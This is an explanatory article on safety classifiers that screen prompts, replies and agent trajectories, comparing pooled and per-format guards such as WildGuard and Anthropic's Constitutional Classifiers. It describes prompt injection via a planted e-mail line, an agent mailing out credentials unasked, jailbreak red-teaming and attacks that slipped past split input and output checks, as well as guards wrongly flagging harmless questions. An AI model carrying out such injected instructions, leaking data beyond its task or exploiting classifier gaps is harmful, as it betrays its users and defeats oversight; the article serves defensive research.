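# One safety classifier for many input formats, and whether attack detection transfers between them

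## What a pooled safety classifier is and what transfer means

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or other content as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to stop harmful requests before it answers them and harmful answers before a user sees them. When the classifier is a language model, researchers usually call it a guard model or guardrail model.

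Content reaches a classifier in different formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation, or the full log of an AI agent's work. A pooled classifier is one classifier trained on several formats and used on all of them. The alternative is one classifier per format, with a rule or a small program (a router) that picks the classifier for each item. Transfer is how well a classifier detects attacks in a format or dataset it was not trained on.

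### Where the classifier sits

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, describes two common positions for a guard model. An input guard screens the prompt before it reaches the main model, which saves the compute of running the main model on blocked prompts. Its targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. An output guard screens the reply, which matters most when an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. Some products use only one of the two, and a single guard model can also score the prompt and the reply in one call.

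Agents add a third position. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mail reader or a web browser, and acts on the text they return, called tool output. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes tool guardrails that check the arguments or results of a tool call. In OpenAI's system, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain and an output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a developer who wants every tool call checked has to attach the check to the tools themselves.

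Tool outputs need screening because they can contain prompt injections, which are instructions placed in content a model reads and meant to make it do something other than what its user or operator asked. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the user's input, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a web page or document that the system later retrieves.

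A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a text) as input instead of the text itself. Probes need little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations.

### One harmful request in five formats

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety case" for an underlying situation, such as an attempt to leak private data, and "view" for each form in which a guard may receive it. The table below shows one case in five formats, adapted from an example in *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guard for AI agents.

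| Format | What reaches the classifier |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request to send the company's database password to an outside address |
| Prompt with its reply | The same request, then a reply that either gives the password or declines |
| Conversation | Several exchanges in which the user asks where the team keeps its passwords, then how the file is laid out, and finally for its contents to go to the outside address |
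| Tool output | An e-mail returned by the agent's mail reader, with an ordinary meeting note and, below it, a line telling the agent to forward the password |
| Agent trajectory | The request, the tool call that opens the password file, the file's contents, and then either a tool call that mails them out or a refusal |

In the original example from Jiang and colleagues, the user only wants help giving a coworker access to a database, and the prompt contains nothing harmful. The agent then opens the secrets file and emails the credentials to an external address without asking, so the harm appears only in the trajectory.

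Pham and colleagues divide a format into six parts: what the guard must judge (the request, the reply or the agent's behavior), how the interaction is structured, who acts in it, how much context the guard gets, whether a written policy is included, and how software turns the input into text. The last part covers, for example, the difference between a chat transcript and a log of tool calls in a data format like JSON. Formats also differ in length. In their training set, a user prompt averages 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a single agent's trajectory averages 1,000.

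An input can be new to a classifier in several ways. A guard trained on prompts and replies may be tested on trajectories, or a guard trained on trajectories may be tested on logs from different software. Pham and colleagues also list policies absent from training, new combinations of familiar parts, and familiar formats with unfamiliar content, such as a kind of medical or financial harm missing from the training data. Real test sets tend to combine several of these changes, which makes it hard to attribute a drop in score to the format alone.

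### The metrics

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 items, 100 of them unsafe, and a classifier flags 80 of the unsafe items and 45 of the safe ones. Its recall, the share of unsafe items it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe items it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.71.

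F1 doesn't count the safe items that a classifier correctly lets through, so it changes with the proportion of unsafe items in the test set even when the classifier stays the same. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic. In AgentHazard, one of the six sets of agent trajectories that Jiang and colleagues used, every item is unsafe. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would get an F1 of 0.65 on a set with ToxicChat's proportion of unsafe items, 0.86 on an evenly split set and 0.89 on a set that was all unsafe, like AgentHazard. Flagging everything in that last set would give a perfect F1 of 1. F1 is therefore a good way to compare two classifiers on the same test set, but a poor way to compare results on prompts with results on trajectories.

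Most classifiers produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. AUC measures how well the scores separate unsafe items from safe ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, two unsafe items might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe items 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsafe item scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

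Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Pham and colleagues sort items into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident about 100 items and right on 70 of them, and 60% confident about another 100 and right on 60. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points. Calibration error matters wherever an operator sends low-confidence items to a human reviewer.

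### Three questions and a table of scores

Deciding whether one classifier should cover many formats involves three separate questions. Does detection learned on one format work on another? Does training on all formats together work better than training on each alone? Does an attack on the classifier itself carry over from one format to another?

The first two fit in a single table. Write S(i, j) for the score on format j of a classifier trained on format i. The entries where i and j are the same show each classifier on its home format, and the remaining entries measure transfer. An extra row holds the pooled classifier's scores, S(pool, j). The pooling gain on format j is then

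G(j) = S(pool, j) − S(j, j),

which can be negative. Here is an invented example. Each entry is recall in percent, with every threshold set so that 5% of the safe items in that format get flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on prompts | Tested on trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 90 | 20 |
| Trajectories only | 35 | 70 |
| Both (pooled) | 91 | 80 |

Attack detection transfers poorly between prompts and trajectories. In one direction, a classifier trained only on the other format scores 20, compared with 70 for one trained on the format being tested. In the other direction, the scores are 35 and 90. Yet training on both formats together raises the score by 1 point on prompts and 10 points on trajectories.

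Numbers like these could arise because each dataset lacks something the other has. The prompt data covers hundreds of harmful subjects but doesn't show whether an agent carried out a request, so a classifier trained on it gives a high score to any trajectory with a harmful request, even if the agent refused. Keeping false positives at 5% then requires a threshold so high that most of the truly harmful trajectories fall below it. The trajectory data does show the difference between acting and refusing, but only for a few dozen subjects, so a classifier trained on it misses other kinds of harm. A pooled classifier can learn the subjects from the prompt data and the difference between acting and refusing from the trajectory data.

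Transfer can also be strong when pooling lowers the score. Suppose a classifier trained on trajectories scored 70 on them, one trained on prompts scored 65, and the pooled one scored 66. Transfer would be nearly as good as training on trajectories, but the pooling gain would be −4.

Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, gives some reason to doubt that transfer scores can predict the gain from pooling. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained networks on every combination of five image tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. They then compared the gain from training two tasks together with published figures on how well the same tasks transfer to each other. The correlation was −0.12 in their first setting and also weak and slightly negative in the other three.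 The evidence is thin, with only ten pairs of tasks per setting, and image tasks differ from one another more than safety labels on two formats do. *It's a Match!* (2023), a later benchmark of methods for predicting the gain, found that some helped with picking a partner task but none predicted the gain perfectly.

The gain also depends on what the separate models are allowed to cost. Standley and colleagues' smaller network did 19% worse when it learned all five tasks than five networks of the same size with one task each. Against five networks a fifth as large, it came out 0.34% ahead. Five full-size guards cost five times as much to store and update as one, though not to run, if each item goes to only one of them. An operator choosing between the two designs has to decide which comparison is the relevant one. (Percentages of this kind are relative. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task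 Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) defines the gain as the drop in loss, or total error, divided by the loss of the separately trained models, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is a gain of 10%. The pooling gain G above is a plain difference in points.)

A middle course between pooling and a dedicated trajectory classifier is to cut the trajectory into pieces that a simpler guard already handles. *AgentDoG* (2026), a study of guards for agents, gave guards one user message and the agent's response at a time, and counted the whole trajectory as unsafe if any of these exchanges was flagged. False positives add up under this rule. With nine exchanges and a 5% false positive rate on each, a harmless trajectory has a 37% chance of being flagged, if the errors are independent. The rule also misses harm that only shows across several steps, each harmless by itself.

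The third question is whether the evasions an attacker finds by trial and error in one format also work in another. Suppose an attacker finds 40 phrases that each get a harmful prompt past the classifier, and 30 of them also work in a tool output. The raw carry-over is 75%. If the classifier already misses 20% of attacks in tool outputs without these phrases, only the excess over 20% counts as transfer. The table of scores cannot answer this question because its test items are fixed, while an attacker adapts. A classifier that transfers well on ordinary attacks may, for the same reason, have the same blind spots across formats.

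The experiments in the following sections compare guards trained on several formats with guards trained on one, leave datasets out of training to see how much detection suffers, and test probes on layouts, languages and media they weren't trained on.

### What helps pooling and what hurts it

One argument for pooling is that the same request can appear in different formats. A request for a stolen password means much the same thing in a prompt as in the middle of a trajectory, so a classifier that has learned to recognize it in one should not have to learn it again for the other. Pooling also adds data, which should help most with formats such as trajectories, where labeled examples are scarce and slow to collect.

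Results from Standley and colleagues weaken that second argument. When they cut their training data to 5%, where pooling should have helped most, in 12 of 20 cases a task did worse when trained with another task than when trained alone.

Capacity also matters, because one network of fixed size has to hold everything that the separate ones held. In the same study, pairing tasks changed performance by −1.15% on average with a small network and by +13.54% with a larger one. The +13.54% average comes from five very big improvements, and the other 15 results average slightly below zero. In the larger network, estimating the orientation of surfaces helped every other task but got worse when paired with three of its four partners. So a pooling gain can be positive for one format and negative for another in the same classifier, and an average over formats would hide this difference.

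#### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. For a safety classifier, a shortcut is a feature such as layout or source that separates safe from unsafe training examples but isn't what makes them safe or unsafe. According to Li and colleagues, if a surface feature of the input carries more information about the training label than the intent behind the input does, training can reach a low error by relying on that feature, without the classifier having to learn to recognize the intent.

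Position is one such feature. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) points out that indirect injections naturally sit in tool outputs, late in the input, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes last as suspect. Li and colleagues tested this by putting two harmless exam questions in each prompt. A Llama 3 model with no special training refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. StruQ trains the main model rather than a separate classifier, but it uses the same kind of data, examples of attacks and of harmless input.

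Trigger words are another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often guard models flag harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. The guard model Granite flagged 2 of 113 prompts (1.77%) with one such word and 12 of 113 (10.62%) with three. These counts are small, so the rates are rough. Another guard model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none.

Shortcuts can ruin transfer even when the format does not change. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested probes on lone prompts, to tell harmful ones from ordinary instructions. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from its own sources but caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a different collection. The researchers also trained probes on several harmful collections, including HarmBench, and then rewrote those prompts to be harmless while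 keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on the same Llama model still flagged about 79% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts. That figure fell to 2% when the harmless versions were paraphrased into other sentence patterns, which shows that the probes had mostly learned how harmful test questions are phrased. A low transfer score between two formats may therefore be mostly due to a difference in data sources, unless the experiment holds the source constant.

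Pooling formats can make one shortcut less reliable, but it can also introduce another. If injections come late in tool outputs but anywhere in prompts, position is no longer a reliable cue across the pool, so the classifier is more likely to learn from the content. But the classifier can also use the format itself as a cue. Suppose 70% of the prompts and 5% of the tool outputs in a pool are unsafe. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that labeled every prompt unsafe and every tool output safe would be right 82.5% of the time without having learned anything about attacks.

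#### Labels that change with the format

The last difficulty is that "unsafe" can mean different things in different formats. A prompt classifier should flag a request to mail out the database password. Jiang and colleagues instructed guards that accept a written criterion to judge a trajectory only by what the agent did, attempted, recommended or meaningfully helped with. Under this rule, a harmful request or an injection does not make a trajectory unsafe if the agent refuses it, ignores it or handles it safely. *AgentDoG* uses the same definition. So trajectories labelled "safe" can contain the same text that makes a prompt unsafe.

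A classifier can reconcile the two because the trajectory includes the refusal. But it has to learn that a few words near the end of a long log outweigh the request at the start, while also training on prompt data in which the request alone determines the label.

The conflict is worse when identical inputs carry different labels. If a user makes a harmful request and the model declines, one dataset may label the exchange unsafe because the request is harmful, while another may label it safe because the reply is fine. If a pool contains 600 such exchanges with the first label and 400 with the second, and nothing in the input indicates which standard applies, no classifier can match the labels on more than 60% of them, regardless of its size or how much data it has.

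The usual remedy is to state in the input what the classifier should judge. The instructions for *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that checks replies as the main model writes them, limit the judgment to the current response, not the user's query. One of NVIDIA's templates, reproduced by Artificial Analysis, requires separate ratings for the user's message and the agent's response. The two labels then no longer contradict each other because they apply to different judgments, and a pooled classifier has to learn to make both.

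Comparisons between guards can mix these questions up. Jiang and colleagues tested two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard on the same trajectories. The smaller one received the agent's actions in the slot for a model's reply, and the larger one received the whole transcript as if it were a user's prompt. The smaller model's average F1 score was 28, and the larger model's was 41. The gap could come from model size, the different questions, or both.

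## WildGuard: one model for prompts, replies and refusals against three single-task models

A fair test of pooling tasks in one model starts both designs from the same base model and trains them on the same data. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind at the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *WILDGUARD*. They trained one guard model to label harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, and three models that each learned only one of these tasks. Newer guards have superseded WildGuard and also handle images, many more languages and long reasoning traces, but the comparison is still useful because the two designs differ in little apart from the pooling.

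### How one guard came to cover prompts and replies

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta introduced the shared design in *Llama Guard*. Moderation services at the time did not distinguish between the risks in a user's message and the risks in a model's answer. Inan and colleagues treated these as two tasks but fine-tuned one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, for both. The instruction in each input specifies whether to judge the user or the agent. They noted that changing this wording took little extra effort.

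On their own test set, the model's area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, its average precision over all levels of recall) was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies. Their main experiments compared it with moderation services such as OpenAI's, not with separately trained prompt and reply models.

One experiment in the Llama Guard paper tested transfer by fine-tuning both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 on ToxicChat, which uses a different definition of harm. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match what Llama 2 reached with all of it. Training on one set of safety labels therefore helped with another, but the result doesn't show transfer to a new format, because ToxicChat consists of prompts, which Llama Guard had already been trained on.

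When WildGuard appeared, some open guards, including Llama Guard, its successor Llama Guard 2 and NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, judged both prompts and replies, while others, such as MD-Judge and BeaverDam, judged only replies. Guards that judge both have since become usual. *PGuard* (2026) describes external guardrails in general as a separate safety model run over the query and the response, and it still includes WildGuard among the guards it tests.

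### One template and four sources of data

WildGuard's template holds a user's prompt and a model's reply. WildGuard then outputs three labels in a fixed order: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it, and whether the reply is harmful. If there is only a prompt, the reply slot stays empty and both reply labels are "N/A".

Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply can be either a refusal or an answer. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, but only the answer is useful.

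Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on 86,759 items from four sources.

| Source | Lone prompts | Prompts with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic direct requests, harmful and harmless | 14,704 | 20,320 |
| Synthetic jailbreaks and harmless prompts in the same style | 22,700 | 17,656 |
| Real user prompts from two public chat collections | 1,888 | 0 |
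| Human-written prompts from earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 0 |

All the training replies are therefore in the synthetic data. GPT-4 checked most of their labels. In an audit of 500 items, it agreed with human annotators on 92% of prompt labels, 95% of refusal labels and 82% of reply-harm labels.

### The comparison with single-task models

The single-task models used the same base model and nearly the same templates, each shortened to one question. Rao and colleagues tested them on public benchmarks and on WildGuardTest, a set of 1,725 human-labeled exchanges held out from their synthetic data. They also tested the refusal models on XSTest, which is mostly safe questions that sound dangerous. The table gives F1 in percent. Its last column uses the single-task scores from the paper's appendix, some of which differ from those in the main text.

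| Task and test | Pooled | Single-task | Pooling gain | Gain with appendix scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, public average | 86.1 | 86.0 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Prompts, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 89.2 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Replies, public average | 82.4 | 76.4 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Replies, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Refusals, XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 87.3 | +1.3 | +1.5 |

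The pooled model's only large gain over the single-task models is on public reply benchmarks. Rao and colleagues conclude that it outperforms them on everything except XSTest refusals, but their main table also shows it scoring slightly lower on WildGuardTest prompts (88.9 against 89.2).

The appendix gives the prompt-only model 88.2 on WildGuardTest prompts and 87.0 on the public average. These look like the correct figures, since the five public scores in the appendix do average 87.0. The prompt-only model also trailed on both the jailbreaks and the direct requests in WildGuardTest, so it could hardly have led there overall. By these figures, the pooled model scores higher on WildGuardTest prompts but lower on the public ones. With either set of figures, the two models perform about equally well on prompts.

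Each score comes from a single training run, because the team lacked the resources for repeats, and there are no error bars. Rao and colleagues also trained the pooled guard from six different base models, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. Across the six, public prompt scores varied by 1.1 points, WildGuardTest reply scores by 3.7 and WildGuardTest refusal scores by 3.5. Changing the base model probably moves scores more than repeating a run would, so these spreads overstate the noise. Still, every difference in the table apart from the 6 points on public replies is smaller than the corresponding spread.

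Even the 6-point gain may be somewhat overstated. The comparison with single-task models used only Mistral, which had the highest public reply score of the six base models (82.4, against an average of 80.5). If part of Mistral's lead was luck, a rerun would give a smaller gain.

The pooled model did slightly better than the single-task models on jailbreaks. On the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, it led by 1.3 points on prompts, 1.2 on replies and 1.5 on refusals. These results aren't independent of each other, because they come from one pooled training run and overlapping test items.

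Even if WildGuard only matches the single-task models on quality, it uses less compute, because an operator who wanted all three labels would otherwise have to run three models of its size on every exchange.

The experiment does not show whether attack detection transfers between formats, since Rao and colleagues report no scores for the prompt-only model on replies or for the reply-only model on prompts. It also combines different tasks as well as different formats, because whether a reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful are separate judgments about the same kind of input.

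### Why replies gained most

The most likely explanation is that the pooled model learned from human-written prompts that the reply-only model never saw. This is conjecture, but a second experiment supports it. Rao and colleagues removed one data source at a time from the pool, and the table shows the resulting F1 on the four public reply benchmarks.

| Model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average |
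|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 82.4 |
| Pooled, without human-written prompts | 87.6 | 56.8 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Reply harm only | 87.2 | 57.5 | 78.5 | 82.6 | 76.4 |

The reply-only model presumably trained on only the 37,976 items that have replies, because prompts without replies have no reply label. When trained without the 9,491 human-written prompts, the pooled model does no better than the reply-only model, and their scores are similar on each benchmark.

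The match also counts against two other explanations for the gain. Without the human-written prompts, the gain disappeared, even though the pool still had the three labels in the same order and 39,292 other lone prompts. One explanation is that the pooled model judges replies better because it labels the request and the refusal first and can use those answers. The other is that any large supply of lone prompts would help by showing the model more kinds of harm.

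The human-written prompts may have helped because most come from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant published by Anthropic. BeaverTails took many of its prompts from the same collection, and SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on prompts from a shared source and have little to do with format. This would also explain why the WildGuardTest reply score barely moved. Its replies come from the same synthetic process as the training replies, so the reply-only model had already been trained on similar material.

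XSTest has no such link to HH-RLHF, and it accounts for about half of the average gain. But it has only 446 replies, of which 78 are harmful according to the paper's table of benchmarks. The main text reverses the harmful and harmless counts. With 78 harmful replies, the gap between 82.6 and 94.7 amounts to roughly 15 to 25 errors. The gains on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails are better supported because those sets are larger, with 2,000 and about 3,000 replies.

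A later guard for specialized fields similarly depends on human-written data. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that removing this data from training lowered the guard's F1 on public reply benchmarks from 78.5 to 73.9.

One more training run could show whether the gain comes from the 9,491 prompts or from pooling itself. Researchers could collect and label replies to those prompts, then add the exchanges to the reply-only model's training data. If that model then matched the pooled one, the prompts would explain the gain, and pooling would only have been an easier way to use them. That would still be useful in practice, because prompts are easier to collect than labeled exchanges.

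BeaverDam, another team's guard trained only on BeaverTails replies, scored 89.9 on the BeaverTails test, ahead of WildGuard's 84.4. On HarmBench replies, BeaverDam scored 58.4 and WildGuard 86.3. The two guards differ in base model and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to pooling, but it does show that a specialist's score on familiar data can be a misleading guide to how it performs on other data.

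Checking both prompts and replies also gives a guard two chances to stop an attack. Rao and colleagues placed several guards around Tulu 2, an open chat model, and sent it 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. Without a guard, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded. WildGuard reduced this to 2.4%, and MD-Judge to 25.7%. WildGuard could block either the prompt or the reply, whereas MD-Judge gave one verdict on the exchange. Two separate guards, one for prompts and one for replies, would also have had two chances.

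### What later guards tested

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a shared guard trained on 1.19 million items, 41% of them prompts and 59% replies. The team tested adding a third label, "controversial", for borderline content, and relabeling the training data to remove errors. Neither test involved separate prompt and reply models.

On ToxicChat, which has a permissive definition of harm, the Qwen team's 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 without the third label and 80.9 with it, when the team counted controversial items as safe. On the stricter Aegis benchmark, counting them as unsafe raised the score from 86.1 to 90.9. The choice of where to separate safe from unsafe therefore changed prompt scores more than pooling did in WildGuard. The Qwen team also found that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about replies. This limits how far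 any single model can raise its average prompt score, which may be another reason WildGuard gained only on replies.

The same choice affects comparisons between old and new guards. The largest Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, against 85.8 for WildGuard, but Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever treatment of controversial items works better on each benchmark. With one treatment throughout, its average is about 86. On replies, Qwen3Guard leads more clearly, by 83.6 to 79.9, with controversial items counted as unsafe.

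Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which checks a reply as the main model writes it, is a compromise between shared and separate models. One network processes the text, and two small output layers on top of it label the prompt and the reply. The Qwen team trained the network and both layers together. Its own non-streaming guard scored about two points higher on average, but the comparison did not include two fully separate networks.

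Other developers also chose a single model:

- **Llama Guard 4.** Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a model card, describes one classifier for prompts and replies, trained jointly on text and images. The description does not compare it with separate models.
- **Granite Guardian.** The usage guidelines in *Granite Guardian* (2024) cover prompts, replies and answers based on retrieved documents, again without such a comparison.
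- **Nemotron 3.5.** Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, present a 4-billion-parameter model for prompts, images and replies, and find it broadly competitive with specialized guards. A comparison with other guards can't isolate pooling if their training data and base models differ too.

Some ablations come closer to answering the question. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a guard on images alone made it worse at judging text, which is a reason to keep text in the training mix. *GLiGuard* (2026) tests a guard with several outputs, flagging a prompt if either the general safety label or the harm-category label indicates harm. This raised average F1 on five prompt benchmarks from 87.0 to 87.7, but lowered F1 on one of them by 4 points. Because both labels came from the same model, the test shows what a second output can add, but not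 whether training the outputs together helped.

The experiment most similar to WildGuard's pools safety policies instead of formats. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers for one policy each, such as detecting prompt injection, and a shared classifier for all the policies. The shared classifier did better, but it had also been trained on 1 million extra synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, which could explain its advantage. The best results came from merging the two kinds of classifier by taking weighted combinations of their parameters. An operator who already has separate guards built on the same base model could try merging without training a shared guard from scratch.

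## Constitutional Classifiers: from separate input and output checks to one that reads the whole exchange

WildGuard always reads the prompt when it labels a reply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models, instead used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply without the prompt. A year later Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both, and published figures that let us compare the two designs.

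### The 2025 system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of rules for sorting topics into harmful and harmless. In the chemical-weapons version, producing the most tightly controlled chemicals counts as harmful, while school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking count as harmless. Phishing and fake IDs are also listed as harmless, because this classifier is meant to ignore harms unrelated to chemical weapons.

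Sharma and colleagues used the rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training wrote requests for every category on the list, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. Software then translated and paraphrased the examples, or combined them with known jailbreak techniques, to vary the wording without changing the meaning. The researchers also added harmless text from contractors. The synthetic harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

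The input classifier gave one verdict on the prompt, while the output classifier scored the reply after every token so that the system could cut it off partway through. In tests, a classifier that writes its verdict as text did better on both inputs and outputs, but the team used per-token scoring for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

Together the two classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The cost figure is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

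Refusals mostly affected specialists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder benchmark.

Sharma and colleagues ran their red-teaming exercise, in which people spent an estimated total of over 3,000 hours trying to break the system, on an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The low refusal rate and the red-teaming result therefore come from different systems. A smaller test on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts measured each classifier's contribution. With Claude's safety training alone, 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

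### What a reply loses without its prompt

A model's advice to take two tablets every six hours may be good for an adult with a headache but dangerous when a parent is asking about a toddler. The parent's question is harmless, and the reply is harmless in most conversations, but the two together are unsafe.

A pair of separate classifiers blocks an exchange if f(prompt) or g(reply) exceeds its threshold. To stop the bad advice to the parent, the pair would have to block either every question about a toddler's dose or every reply with that adult dose. A classifier that computes a single score h(prompt, reply) can block the adult dose only when the question is about a toddler. More training data would not fix the output classifier, because its input does not include the prompt.

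Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to produce replies that nobody could interpret without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testing at Anthropic still found attacks that got past both classifiers by exploiting the fact that they checked prompts and replies separately.

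Such attacks tend to make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Neither attack used replies that only make sense alongside the prompt, so these figures don't measure how much answer quality would drop in attacks that do.

### The exchange classifier against the earlier pair

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. As Claude writes its reply, the classifier scores the new text in batches, each time with the whole conversation as context. Because of caching, it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch.

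Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with their newer version of the separate input and output classifiers. They trained both systems on synthetic data about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then paid red-teamers to find jailbreaks that worked across eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

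The table shows the results, along with those of two later systems described below. Compute is relative to the pair.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
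| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier halved the rates of both vulnerabilities and refusals compared with the separate input and output classifiers, but took 50% more compute to run. Serious attacks also seemed to take longer to find. Four attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

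The robustness result is based on a small number of vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally easy to break and each query were an independent attempt, a difference at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result that good would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but those systems also differ from the separate input and output classifiers in other ways.

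The comparison changed the classifier's size as well as its context. The pair's output classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier, which was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are consistently more robust. Testing an output classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier, but with access only to replies, would have separated the two effects. Cunningham and colleagues report no such test. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

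#### More context is different from more formats

Any advantage the exchange classifier has comes from having more information about each item, so it doesn't show that pooling helps, even though one classifier replaced two. Pooling lone prompts with agent trajectories adds training examples but no extra context for each item. A closer parallel for agents would be a classifier that reads a tool output together with the user's request.

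Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as the exchange classifier without any further training. Its success on prompts with partial replies may not show transfer to a new format, because the input classifier in the 2025 system was already instructed to judge whether any turn in a dialogue was harmful, whether it came from the user or the assistant, including unfinished replies. If the 2026 version kept those instructions, the format was hardly new to it. The team also didn't train a dedicated exchange classifier for comparison, so we can't calculate how much performance they lost by reusing the input classifier.

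### A cheap first stage for all traffic

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used two exchange classifiers in sequence. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes those that score above a threshold to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal, so the team could set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

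The cost of a cascade per exchange is roughly

C = c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and e is the share of traffic that the first one escalates. Here the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

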